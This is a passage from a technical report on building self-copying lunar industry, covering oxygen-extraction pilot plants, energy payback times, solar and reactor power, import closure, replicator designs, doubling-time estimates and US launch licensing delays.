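| Magnetic, thermal or gas extraction at asteroids | 3 | No reliable figure | Laboratory work, one refinery in orbit that never started |

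NASA's test reactor would make about 0.6 tonnes of oxygen a year if it could run continuously. Both Turyshev and Leger et al. consider a pilot plant that would make 100 tonnes of product a year, about 160 times as much. A 10,000-tonne seed that doubled in two years would have to make 5,000 tonnes of finished equipment a year, 50 times the pilot plant's output.

Durability is a bigger problem than size. A company can build 160 reactors, but they would have to run for years, and the longest electrolysis run in NASA's test was nine hours. At the ilmenite model's rate, a 100-tonne oxygen plant would also have to dig 40,000 tonnes of soil a year, more than 100,000 times the mass of all the Apollo samples.

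### Work for AI and work for the Moon

AI could do a lot of the remaining development quickly. Simulation and cheap prototypes speed up work such as choosing electrode materials, modelling heat flow through a melt and designing the missing soil feeders. AI may help even more with control, because the soil's composition varies between loads and an on-site AI could adjust the temperature and voltage for each batch, as a very good furnace operator would.

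Robots that can carry out repairs would also reduce how durable lunar hardware must be before launch. Engineers now have to design it to work for years without maintenance. If robots can replace an electrode every week, an electrode that lasts a month is good enough, so the plant could fly much earlier.

Testing for dust wear is harder to speed up. Simulants copy the minerals in lunar soil fairly well, but they don't match all of its jagged glass or the way its grains behave after billions of years in a vacuum. Soil flow is another problem, because grains that pour through a hopper on Earth may clump and jam when they weigh a sixth as much. Engineers could run machinery at lunar gravity for months in a large orbiting centrifuge, rather than for 20 seconds in an aircraft, but they would still need real lunar soil for the tests.

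Intelligence is least useful where data about the ore are missing. No lander has sampled lunar ice, so nobody knows whether it is frost between loose grains or a cement as hard as concrete. A planner with plenty of rockets could send machines for both cases, or avoid the question by starting with dry soil.

### Time to a pilot plant

Turyshev thinks that, with sustained investment, pilot plants are a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years and an industry that can replace its own equipment would take decades more. The study's 100-tonne pilot plant would take three years to reach full output. Over ten years, it would cut deliveries from Earth from 1,000 tonnes to 419 tonnes, which includes the imports the plant would still need.

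A rough schedule leads to a similar conclusion. At today's pace, VIPER and PROMISE should finish measuring the ice around 2030. A small test unit would then take perhaps five years to design, land and run. The full pilot plant would take another four to build and deliver. The second column assumes capable robots, frequent cargo flights and the six rounds of lunar testing from the earlier development example, which take about 13 months.

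| Step | Years at today's pace | Years with abundant AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the ice | 4 | 1 |
| Design and test a small unit on the Moon | 5 | 1.5 |
| Build and land the pilot plant | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reach full output | 3 | 1 |
| Total using ice | 16 | 4 |
| Total using dry soil | 12 | 3 |

The times in the first column could easily be too short. By the middle of 2026, NASA's programme of commercial deliveries had made only one fully successful Moon landing, by Moon Monday's count. NASA's larger cargo landers will carry about 15 tonnes each, so landing 419 tonnes would take 28 deliveries. *NASA's Human Landing System* (Creech) gives fiscal years 2032 and 2033 as the earliest dates for the first two.

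The second column depends mostly on how many things go wrong on the Moon. If dust or clogging forced engineers to start over with a new design after the first six rounds, the dry-soil total would rise by a year and a half, to four and a half years.

These three to five years are part of the one to eleven years already allowed for development, so they don't add to the total. They also overlap with roughly the first four years of build-up on Earth, so an early mover with good rockets could have a working pilot plant at about the time the seed was ready to launch. To make 100 tonnes of oxygen a year from dry soil, that plant would need about 280 kilowatts of continuous power if it matched the modelled efficiency of hydrogen reduction. It would need four to six times as much if it were no more efficient than NASA's test reactor.

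## Energy supply and power per kilogram

A pilot plant could run on a few hundred kilowatts from generators brought from Earth, but an industry that copies itself also has to build its own power stations. Every kilogram of metal, glass or silicon takes energy to make, and some of that material has to go into new generators. If a generator takes years to produce as much energy as was used to make it, the industry can't grow quickly, however good its robots are.

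### Payback time as a speed limit

Specific power is the power a generator delivers per kilogram of its mass. Energy payback time is how long the generator must run to produce the energy it took to build it. The two are linked:

energy payback time = energy to make a kilogram ÷ power from a kilogram

Suppose equipment takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, a figure between those for low-grade steel and aluminium on Earth. A solar array that delivers 100 watts per kilogram then takes about 12 days (a million seconds) to generate the energy used to make it. A reactor that delivers 7 watts per kilogram takes about 165 days.

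If generators put all their power into making more generators, each produces the energy for one copy of itself per payback time. Therefore

growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.69 times the payback time, or 8 days for the array and nearly four months for the reactor. A real industry grows more slowly because it also has to use energy to make furnaces, robots and everything else.

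### Binder's minimal solar system

Power generation is one of the slowest things to copy on Earth. Binder calculates that in an automated economy running on today's solar farms, the power sector would need 1.6 years to generate the electricity required to build its own replacement. The steel industry could make the steel for its own replacement in under three weeks.

The minimal solar power system that Binder designed in 2026 could copy itself far sooner. Much of an ordinary panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, nearly all panels are new, so Binder's need to last only one year. Each panel is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground and is held down by steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures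 visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared. Each square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and produces an average of 40 watts.

A solar power system that sends power 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night takes 0.9 megajoules of energy to build per watt of average output. Panels account for 0.15 of that, batteries for 0.17, and cables, converters and pylons for the remaining 0.57. The system produces as much energy as was used to build it in 10.4 days.

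The factories cost energy too. In a slow-growing economy, the energy that built a smelter is spread over decades of metal. In a fast-growing one most smelters are new and have made little so far, so each kilogram carries more of the cost. Binder's figures give

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

The highest growth rate that fits this equation and the speed limit is about 5.4% a day. At that rate, the payback time is nearly 19 days and the doubling time is 13 days. Construction and processing delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

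Parts of the design are unproven. Manufacturers don't yet make these two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale, and the catalyst in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to size the 36 kinds of plant in the supply chain, and most of the important ones came out lighter than their present-day equivalents. But even with factories as heavy as today's, the system would double in about a month. More importantly, the calculation covers only power, and Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could well take longer to copy.

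### What changes off Earth

Forethought estimates that a panel in a well-chosen orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Binder's film would gain more, because on Earth it lies flat and gets dirty. If it faced the Sun constantly in space and kept its 25% efficiency, it would deliver 340 watts per square metre, more than eight times its average on Earth.

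Space also has no rain or wind. About three-quarters of the energy needed to make Binder's panel goes into plastic sheets and moisture barriers, and a panel in a vacuum could do without most of those layers. It would still need protection from ultraviolet light and radiation, and near the Moon's equator it would have to survive a temperature swing of nearly 300 degrees between noon and night.

Leaving out the plastic would also save carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. Each square metre of the film contains about 60 grams of it, the same amount as in 600 kilograms of dry lunar soil. Copper is even scarcer, at around ten parts per million, but aluminium is plentiful and also conducts well. Perovskites need lead, iodine and caesium, so lunar factories would probably make silicon cells instead.

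*A very high energy hadron collider on the Moon* (2021) warns that radiation and daytime heat can severely damage solar panels on the lunar surface. This damage is a bigger problem for a base whose panels are meant to last for decades than for a fast-growing industry. If the industry doubled every year, three-quarters of its panels would be less than two years old.

### Arrays and reactors compared

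Roll-out solar wings have the best flight record. They power the International Space Station and flew on DART, the probe NASA crashed into an asteroid. Redwire's *ROSA* lists models delivering 71 to 124 watts per kilogram when new. LaPointe (2023) gives DART's requirement as more than 100, but Redwire's model with the same power output as DART's wings delivers 92. NASA's survey of small-satellite equipment lists most rigid panels at 18 to 90 watts per kilogram and flexible ones at up to 140.

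Very large arrays could produce more power per kilogram. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) describes an unbuilt power satellite with 11.5 square kilometres of panels and a total mass of 5,900 tonnes, or about half a kilogram per square metre. With 30% efficient cells, it would generate about 800 watts per kilogram before transmission losses.

Panels made from lunar soil would be much heavier. A sheet of glass two millimetres thick weighs about 5 kilograms per square metre. If impure silicon limited a panel of that weight to 10% efficiency, the panel would deliver about 27 watts per kilogram in full sunlight.

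Reactors deliver less power per kilogram than solar panels but work in the dark. In 2022 NASA paid for three reactor designs that had to produce 40 kilowatts and weigh under six tonnes, according to Payload's *NASA reaffirms commitment to lunar nuclear power this decade*. By 2025 it wanted 100 kilowatts from less than 15 tonnes (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on lunar and Mars fission power system*). Both targets work out to just under 7 watts per kilogram. They may be optimistic, since E&E News' *NASA space launch sets stage for nuclear power on the moon* reports that Lockheed Martin's reactor might exceed 15 tonnes.

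| Generator | Watts per kilogram | Payback at 100 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Power satellite (design only) | About 800 | 1.4 days |
| Flexible arrays for small satellites | 100–140 | 8–12 days |
| Roll-out wings | 71–124 | 9–16 days |
| Rigid panels for small satellites | 18–90 | 13–64 days |
| Panels from lunar soil (rough estimate) | 27 | 43 days |
| Planned lunar reactors | About 7 | 165 days |

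The solar figures assume constant sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun. Today's high-efficiency space cells probably take far more than 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, so their payback times would be longer.

The 100-kilowatt reactor was supposed to be ready for launch by the end of 2029, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*. The White House has since scaled back the plan. Its April memorandum (2026) calls for a lunar reactor of at least 20 kilowatts, ready for launch by 2030, and postpones the 100-kilowatt target to the 2030s. NASA requested proposals for the smaller reactor, Lunar Reactor-1, on 23 November and wants it to run for at least five years (Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026)). The first test unit will use electric heaters instead of a nuclear core, and NASA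 has allowed 18 months for hardware tests, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Seeks 20-Kilowatt Reactor Design for a Future Moon Base* (2026). China and Russia aim to build a lunar reactor by 2036, Fox News reports.

### Power for a first refinery

A refinery that makes 1,000 tonnes of metal, glass and silicon a year at 100 megajoules (28 kilowatt-hours) per kilogram would need 3.2 megawatts on average, the output of about 160 Lunar Reactor-1s. If each kilogram of product took as much energy as a kilogram of oxygen did in NASA's molten-soil test, the refinery would need 11 to 15 megawatts.

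In constant sunlight, the larger roll-out solar wings, at 85 watts per kilogram, would weigh 37 tonnes for a supply of 3.2 megawatts. They would also need stands, because they are designed for weightlessness. For the same power, reactors that met NASA's 100-kilowatt target would weigh about 475 tonnes, or five Starship cargoes. The refinery would take two weeks to produce the wings' weight in material and just under six months to produce the reactors' weight.

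Over most of the Moon, though, the Sun sets for 354 hours at a time.

| Power supply for the refinery | Tonnes landed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Solar wings on a polar ridge | 40–55 | Very few sites |
| Solar wings elsewhere, with the refinery idle at night | 75 | Twice as much refining equipment for the same output |
| Reactors | 475 | Nobody has run one on the Moon |
| Solar wings and lithium batteries | 4,300 | Mass |

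The polar ridges offer the lightest power supply for a first plant, but they have little room for expansion. *Towers on the Peaks of Eternal Light* (2021) calculates how much power the ridges could supply once towers start to shade one another. With towers up to 20 metres high, sites sunlit more than 70% of the time could supply at most 55 megawatts, enough for 17 such refineries. Sites sunlit more than 90% of the time could supply only 6 megawatts. Towers two kilometres high would raise the 55-megawatt limit to 21 gigawatts, about a thousandth of line C (20 terawatts).

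Batteries are too heavy to ship at this scale. A proposed radio telescope on the far side of the Moon would use only 620 watts at night, but it would need more than 220 kilowatt-hours of storage to last one night, according to *Large-scale Array for Radio Astronomy on the Farside* (2024). The best lithium batteries in New Space Economy's *NASA State of the Art Report* (2024) hold 265 watt-hours per kilogram. Spread over a lunar night, that is 0.75 watts per kilogram, about a ninth of what a reactor delivers.

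Batteries made on the Moon might be more practical. Binder's design uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron. They consist mostly of iron ore, so they take only about 6 megajoules per kilogram to make. With enough batteries to last a lunar night, Binder's system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about two months, if it didn't have to send power far. But each watt would need 0.8 kilograms of battery, plus tanks of oxygen to replace the air that the batteries would use on Earth.

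Shutting down at night avoids the need for energy storage, but molten material would solidify in the furnaces unless something kept them hot. Nuclear reactors avoid that problem and could work anywhere. A 3.2-megawatt plant would split only about 5 kilograms of uranium a year, so fuel deliveries would be light, although each reactor has to hold much more fuel than it uses. Making the rest of the reactor locally would be harder than supplying the fuel.

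Satellites could also beam power to the surface by laser. Turyshev (2025), in *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface*, calculates that a satellite with a 100-kilowatt laser and an optical array ten metres across would deliver 30 to 50 kilowatt-hours a day to a polar site. That averages 1.3 to 2.1 kilowatts, so the refinery would need 1,500 to 2,500 satellites. Turyshev favours reactors for steady loads at a fixed site and lasers for users such as rovers in dark craters.

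The longest demonstrations of beamed power reported in *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications* (2026) covered much less than the distance to a lunar orbit. In 1975 a microwave link delivered 30 kilowatts over 1.5 kilometres, and a more recent laser link turned 1,035 watts of light into 152 watts of electricity a kilometre away. Popular Science's *This giant solar power station could beam energy to lunar bases* describes a proposed station that would send down 23 megawatts, enough for seven refineries, using solar cells made largely from lunar material.

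A large industry could instead run cables to the sunlit side. The lunar collider proposal includes a belt of solar panels 100 kilometres wide around the Moon, and half the belt would always be in daylight. At 20% efficiency, such a belt at the equator would average about 95 terawatts, so one 21 kilometres wide would reach line C. A first ring could be much shorter if it circled a pole. At 80 degrees latitude, the far side is about 950 kilometres away along the ring, similar to the transmission distance in Binder's design, though the panels would have to stand upright to face the low Sun.

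### Getting rid of heat

The refinery would have to radiate away most of its 3.2 megawatts as heat. A perfect radiator at 1,200 kelvin, about the temperature of a hot furnace wall, gives off 118 kilowatts per square metre, so 27 square metres would be enough. At 330 kelvin, a reasonable limit for electronics, the same heat would need about 4,700 square metres. Letting the furnaces radiate directly would therefore reserve the large radiators for chips and motors. Near the equator, the ground at noon is hotter than the electronics, so those radiators would have to face the sky.

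The space station's radiators reject about 13 watts per kilogram. If similar radiators had to reject all the refinery's heat, they would weigh 240 tonnes, more than six times as much as its solar wings. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the mass to between 9 and 19 tonnes, but nobody has used them on that scale. Heat would limit the whole project of dismantling Mercury, but for lunar industry it is a design problem for each plant, because even at line C the industry's waste heat would be less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the Moon.

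### When energy is the limit

The payback rule also applies to an entire industry if the power is averaged over all its equipment. The table assumes that power supplies make up a fifth of the industry's mass and that all their output goes into making new equipment. The last column uses 400 megajoules per kilogram, roughly what NASA's test reactor used per kilogram of oxygen.

| Power supply | Watts per kilogram of all equipment | Shortest doubling time at 100 megajoules | At 400 megajoules |
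|---|---|---|---|
| 100-watt-per-kilogram arrays in constant sunlight | 20 | 40 days | 5 months |
| Panels from lunar soil, sunlit half the time | 2.7 | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| Reactors | 1.4 | 19 months | 6.3 years |
| Solar wings with lithium batteries | 0.15 | 15 years | 60 years |

Energy is most likely to limit growth early on, when refining is wasteful and panels are heavy. At 400 megajoules per kilogram, neither lunar panels nor reactors could support a two-year doubling time unless they made up more than a fifth of the industry's mass. At 100 megajoules, either could do so without exceeding that share. Doubling every two years would then take 1.1 watts per kilogram of equipment, about a ninth of the 10 watts assumed in the earlier examples, leaving the rest for computing or sale.

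With lightweight solar arrays in constant sunlight, energy would limit only an industry trying to double within weeks, and such an industry would probably hit another limit first. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy on Earth, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because the economy still has to make its machine tools and steel.

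## From a first plant to factories that copy themselves

A growing off-world industry has to either make its machine tools, steel and everything else it uses in its own plants or import them from Earth. The share it makes itself, called its closure, determines how long it can keep doubling.

### How imports end exponential growth

While the industry is small, its imports fit on a few rockets. But they double whenever the industry does, and eventually they fill every rocket. From then on the industry adds the same amount each year:

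largest yearly output = yearly deliveries from Earth ÷ (1 − closure)

The table shows how large an industry grows before this happens, if it doubles every two years and delivers 10 watts per kilogram. Current US launch licences and applications would allow about 900 tonnes of lunar cargo a year, and launching a million tonnes a year to low orbit would allow about 62,500 tonnes.

| Closure | Imports per 1,000 tonnes | Size when doubling stops, 900 tonnes a year | Size when doubling stops, 62,500 tonnes a year |
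|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tonnes | 26,000 tonnes (0.26 GW) | 1.8 million tonnes (18 GW) |
| 99% | 10 tonnes | 260,000 tonnes (2.6 GW) | 18 million tonnes (180 GW) |
| 99.9% | 1 tonne | 2.6 million tonnes (26 GW) | 180 million tonnes (1.8 TW) |
| 99.99% | 100 kilograms | 26 million tonnes (260 GW) | 1.8 billion tonnes (18 TW) |

At 99% closure and the higher launch rate, the industry would stop doubling before it reached line C (20 terawatts), and would then need more than 300 years of steady additions to get there.

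Chips and bearings keep for years, so stockpiling them relaxes the limit. An industry that starts at 10,000 tonnes and doubles every two years takes 35 years to reach line C. If the rockets flew full throughout, they would deliver 2.2 million tonnes, enough for an industry with an average closure of 99.9%. An industry that doubled every four months would have only six years to stockpile, so it would need an average closure of 99.98%.

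### Designs for a seed

The best-known design comes from *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study. In this design, a 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon, where robots pave a platform with melted rock. They set up a chemical plant, workshops and an assembly line on the platform, under a roof of solar cells. With 1.7 megawatts of power, the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own parts a year.

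The team chose both the mass and the one-year copying time in advance. It estimated that the output they imply would require between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery, so the two assumptions are at least compatible. But the year is a working year, which the study's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because the factory stops for the lunar night. The team forecasts that output could reach 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 working years, or 36 calendar years. This forecast assumes that all the factories help to build each new one, so that new machines start work sooner. If each factory built only its own copies, output at that point would be 13 million tonnes a year.

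The self-copying starship that Armstrong and Sandberg cite is much slower. In the original paper, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), a 443-tonne seed spends 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, which spends another 500 years building one new starship. Freitas chose these periods in advance and sized the fuel-gathering fleet to fit them, so slow fuel gathering is not the cause, contrary to what Armstrong and Sandberg suggest.

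The starship's seed would double only about every 52 years, in large part because it would need to process so much ore. Freitas based its composition on everything American industry consumed, a total of 84 elements, some of them very rare. The NASA team calculated that a factory with this composition would have to process 2,984 tonnes of lunar soil per tonne of equipment. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 tonnes.

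Metzger and colleagues propose starting with less equipment and accept that it can't copy itself. The first generation of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes diggers, small refineries, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These machines build a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work because the local alloys are poor. Later generations improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth.

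If the factories work at full speed, 41 tonnes landed from Earth grow into 40,000 tonnes of equipment. At half speed, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into only 156 tonnes, but the industry then needs no more imports. The slower industry is about eight doublings behind at that point, and the delay in the model is eight years, which implies a doubling time of about a year. Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough.

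The smallest and most cautious design, from *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020), is an asteroid probe of under 100 kilograms that could make about 70% of its own mass with near-term technology. It would print the structure and mechanical parts of each copy, but carry the chips, solar cells, wiring and optics from Earth. It would stop copying itself when those ran out.

| Design | Seed | Closure | Doubling time |
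|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's starship | 443 tonnes | 100% | 52 years |
| NASA summer study | 100 tonnes | 100% in principle, 90–95% recommended | 1.4–2 calendar years, from an assumed copying time |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12–41 tonnes, landed in stages | Rises to 100% | About 1 year |
| Borgue and Hein's probe | Under 100 kilograms | About 70% | Depends on imported parts |

Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with crude machines because launches were expensive. A planner who could land 10,000 tonnes could send more than a thousand of their starting sets, or use much of that mass for specialised machines that a small seed would have to leave out. The larger seed would skip several doublings and probably the crudest generations too.

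### Why the last few per cent are hard

Closure gets much harder as it approaches 100%. In the NASA study, a factory could get more than 90% of its material from 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of equipment, but getting the rest would take ten to a thousand times as much soil. The study therefore suggested importing the last 5 to 10% as "vitamins". This is sensible for a factory that stays small, but the need for imports would stop a large industry from growing by doubling long before it reached line C.

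Some of these vitamins are rare elements. Ordinary oil evaporates in a vacuum, so spacecraft often use a dry lubricant, molybdenum disulphide. By the study's figures, making a kilogram of it would require the molybdenum from about 1,150 tonnes of lunar soil. A kilogram of tungsten for cutting tools would require 2,800 tonnes. Designers can avoid many of these elements by accepting tools that wear out sooner or bearings that run hotter, but making replacement parts then takes up factory time.

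Bearings are hard to make mainly because they have to be so accurate. Engineers in the nineteenth century made very flat surfaces by rubbing three metal plates against each other in pairs, then used these surfaces to build better machine tools. An off-world workshop could make its own precise tools the same way, though importing a few good measuring instruments would be quicker. Rubber seals would use up scarce carbon, but welded joints or soft metal rings could replace them in many places.

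Chemicals could be a bigger problem than any single part. The NASA factory dissolves minerals in hydrofluoric acid, and dissolving a kilogram of lunar soil completely would take about a kilogram of acid. The soil contains only 0.17 grams of fluorine per kilogram, so the plant would have to recover more than 99.98% of its fluorine each time to avoid importing any. If it dissolved 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of equipment and lost 0.1% of the fluorine, it would need almost 40 kilograms from Earth for every tonne it built, which alone would limit closure to about 96%.

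Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, plans lunar industry around this problem, with processes that recycle all their reagents and asteroid material to supply what lunar soil lacks. Ellery's group has worked on printing motors and simple circuits from the same few materials, since nearly every machine needs both. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that even nuclear reactors could be built from lunar resources, on the model of Britain's early Magnox reactors. Those ran on natural uranium, so a lunar version would not need an enrichment plant. But each reactor also used roughly a thousand tonnes of graphite, as much carbon as 10 million tonnes of dry lunar soil contains.

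### Chips as the last import

Computer chips are the hardest parts to make and among the easiest to ship. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon weigh about 150 tonnes each, more than the NASA seed, and a chip factory needs hundreds of other machines. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment just to build dust-free laboratories, and expected the first lunar chips to be much cruder than those from Earth.

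Chip-making machinery also produces very little for its weight. Freitas estimated that a one-tonne robot doing heavy processing could produce its own weight in goods in about a week, while one making chips at the rates of factories at the time would take 32 years. The NASA design includes only about three tonnes of machinery for electronics. At Freitas's rate, that machinery would need 23 years to make the seed's 2.2-tonne computer, so the one-year copying time is hard to believe unless the chips are imported.

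Importing chips would work for a long time. In Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, electronics make up about 5% of the mass, and chips are a tiny part of that. If each tonne of equipment needs 100 grams of chips, one 100-tonne Starship cargo would supply a million tonnes of equipment, enough for the first six or seven doublings of a 10,000-tonne seed. An industry at line C would have used 200,000 tonnes of chips, or about three years of lunar deliveries at the higher launch rate.

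Metzger and colleagues expected that launching chips would become too expensive within a few decades, but they assumed launch prices of about $10,000 per kilogram. If launches became a hundred times cheaper, the industry could double another six or seven times for the same total launch cost. Earth's supply of chips might run short before its supply of rockets does. Chip-makers now use very roughly 15,000 tonnes of silicon wafers a year, so supplying an industry on the way to line C would require many more chip factories on Earth.

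Soon after line C, shipping chips from Earth becomes too slow to sustain growth. Three more doublings would take another 1.4 million tonnes of chips, which is more than 20 years of deliveries at the same rate. Line D (1% of the Sun's output) is about 37 doublings beyond line C. Until the industry makes its own chips, whoever controls the supply from Earth can stop its growth.

Designers can reduce the number of chips an industry needs. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) gives simple machines mechanical controls, which are easier to make than semiconductors. Vacuum tubes could control a pump or a furnace, but not run the AI. A leading AI chip from 2022 has 80 billion transistors, and that many one-gram tubes would weigh 80,000 tonnes.

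### How fast could a factory copy itself?

Estimates of the copying time run from days to decades, and nobody has tested any of them. The NASA team proposed working up to a self-copying factory in four steps on Earth. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, then make other products too, then make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. Borgue and Hein reviewed the field in 2020 and found that all existing self-copying machines used prefabricated parts, so engineers had not got beyond the early steps in the 40 years since NASA's proposal.

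People who expect very short copying times usually point to biology. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, and Armstrong and Sandberg conclude from bacteria, seeds and acorns that a 30-gram replicator is reasonable. But acorns also suggest that copying can be slow, because an oak usually takes 20 years or more to produce its first crop. Light solar arrays would allow an industry to double in about 40 days, but the rest of its machinery would probably take longer to copy.

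Judging by present-day manufacturing, a factory would need a year or more to copy itself. Metzger and colleagues found that the copying time depends most on the speed of the printers. Metal and plastic printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed one generation of equipment could take up to ten years to build the next. Each added printer helps less, because it has to be copied too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to produce its own weight. Printing moulds and casting parts in them would be much faster, and could cut the copying time to months.

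### What AI changes

AI removes some of the obstacles these designs faced. Borgue and Hein kept their probe small partly because the AI of 2020 could not manage a large mine and factory. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* calls a lunar outpost alongside the growing industry highly desirable, but capable robots could do the repairs and adjustments that people would otherwise do. Faster robots also reduce the mass that has to come from Earth. In Metzger and colleagues' model, the landed mass rises to 83 tonnes if robots assemble machines at a third of the expected speed, and falls to 12 tonnes if they work at three times that speed. Ellery doubts that language models are suited to such work, because they lack direct contact with the physical world. If that is right, the seed would leave Earth later, after engineers had developed better robots.

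Design may benefit even more. To raise closure, engineers have to list every part, find the ones the factory can't make, and add machines to make them. Those machines have parts of their own, which may require still more machines. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average half a new kind, the list grows to 2,000 kinds. At 0.9 of a new kind, it grows to 10,000, and at one or more, it never stops growing. The NASA team found its own procedure for this cumbersome, but AI could search millions of designs for one with a short list. It could then test the result on Earth with artificial lunar soil, completing the last of the team's four steps before launch.

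AI can shorten the list of parts, but the factory still has to make everything left on it. Even Binder's minimal solar power system needs 36 kinds of plant. Freitas and Gilbreath noted that a complete set of machines can exist, because Earth's industry makes all its own machines. But they did not know how small such a set could be, and nobody has found out since. Some steps also take time no matter how capable the operator is. For example, a modern chip spends about three months in the factory going through hundreds of processes.

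### Slow, middle and fast doubling times

These considerations suggest three doubling times for an off-world industry that starts from a 10,000-tonne seed. The closure figures assume deliveries of 62,500 tonnes a year and full use of stockpiling.

| Case | Doubling time | Conditions | Average closure needed to reach line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 years | Wasteful refining, heavy local solar panels, frequent breakdowns | 99.7% |
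| Middle | 2 years | Present manufacturing methods, fully automated, working about half the time | 99.9% |
| Fast | 4 months | Constant sunlight, simple designs, quick casting, imported chips | 99.98% |

The slow case allows for problems that compound one another. Locally made panels and inefficient refining could by themselves lengthen the doubling time to 3.3 years, and replacing worn-out machines would use up some of the output. The middle case starts from Binder's 1.2 years for an automated economy on Earth, which includes construction delays, and lengthens this because most lunar sites are dark half the time. It also matches the slower of the NASA study's two growth rates. The fast case uses the lower end of Binder's four to eight months for an improved economy on Earth. An off-world industry might match that because it needs no houses or consumer goods, but only if its designers solve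 nearly all the closure problems before launch.

Doubling industrial capacity in days or weeks would probably require nanotechnology or something equally far from present machinery, so that pace is a poor basis for planning. Two years is the most reasonable single estimate of the doubling time for an industry built with methods engineers already understand. AI could gradually shorten that time by redesigning each generation of machines.

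The first few doublings could still take up most of the time. If the first three took five years each, while operators learned what breaks, and each later one took four months, the industry would reach line C in about 20 years, with 15 of them spent on the first three doublings.

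## Law, licensing and politics as sources of delay

A year or two of paperwork would matter little if the industry took 35 years to reach line C, but it would matter much more if the industry could get there in six. American rules matter most for now, because the United States accounted for 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025 (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, *U.S. Space Dominance*, 2026).

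### Launch licences and environmental reviews

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American commercial launches. It has 180 days to decide once it accepts an application, and over a recent two-year period it took 93 days on average. Neither figure includes the time a company spends getting its application accepted.

Changing a flight plan can mean another wait for a licence. In September 2024 SpaceX complained that it had been ready to fly the fifth Starship since August but did not expect a licence before November, according to AVweb's *FAA Under Fire For Space Launch Licensing Delays*. An FAA official replied that the timing depends on the company's choices, SpaceNews reported. The rocket flew on 13 October, about two months after SpaceX said it was ready.

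Environmental reviews take longer. According to Florida Media Now's *SpaceX Starship Approved To Launch From Kennedy Space Center* (2026), the Florida review began in May 2024 and ended with a final decision on 29 January 2026, about 20 months later. The FAA's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle* allows 44 launches a year but does not guarantee a licence, and it lists other permits SpaceX may need, such as those for air pollution and stormwater. The review probably delayed SpaceX very little, because a NASA assessment in 2019 had already let construction begin and SpaceX was still preparing its Florida pads in late 2026.

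In June 2022, the FAA finished its review of Starship launches from Texas and attached more than 75 conditions. It issued the first launch licence ten months later. It allowed five orbital launches a year at first and raised the limit to 25 in May 2025.

These annual limits are a bigger obstacle to an off-world factory than the wait for a licence. Launching a 10,000-tonne seed factory would take about 1,600 flights, or 36 years at Florida's limit of 44 a year. Licensing 2,000 flights a year would take about 45 approvals the size of Florida's. The reviews would take 75 years if the FAA did them one after another, or 20 months if it did them all at once, provided that anyone could find 45 suitable sites.

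The US government is trying to remove most of this work. An August 2025 executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register), told the transport secretary to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launches. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) then proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental laws. The waiver would apply to launch licences in general rather than case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

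The law allows such a waiver only where a requirement isn't necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. FLYING reports that environmental groups and aviation safety advocates strongly oppose the proposal. California has filed formal comments against it. Morgan Lewis expects disputes over how far the secretary's power extends. If a court struck the waiver down after two years, companies that had relied on it might have to start their reviews from the beginning.

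Safety rules would also need rethinking at high launch rates. The FAA's limit is one expected casualty per 10,000 operations, so 10,000 launches a year could injure or kill one person a year on average and still comply. A failure also usually grounds the rocket. After the first Starship flight destroyed much of its pad in April 2023, the second had to wait seven months. If each failure grounded the rocket for even a week, it would never fly at the two failures a week estimated earlier for 10,000 flights a year. The FAA can already let a rocket return to flight while an investigation is open, and it would have to do so routinely.

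The US government hasn't settled on how many launches to prepare for. In July the FAA forecast 507 commercial operations in 2036. A month later the Department of Transportation, which oversees it, expected 10,000 launches and re-entries by 2035, about twenty times as many. If the FAA hires staff for the lower number, a licensing backlog could limit the number of launches, although AI could do much of the checking.

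### Radio, mining approval, reactors and exports

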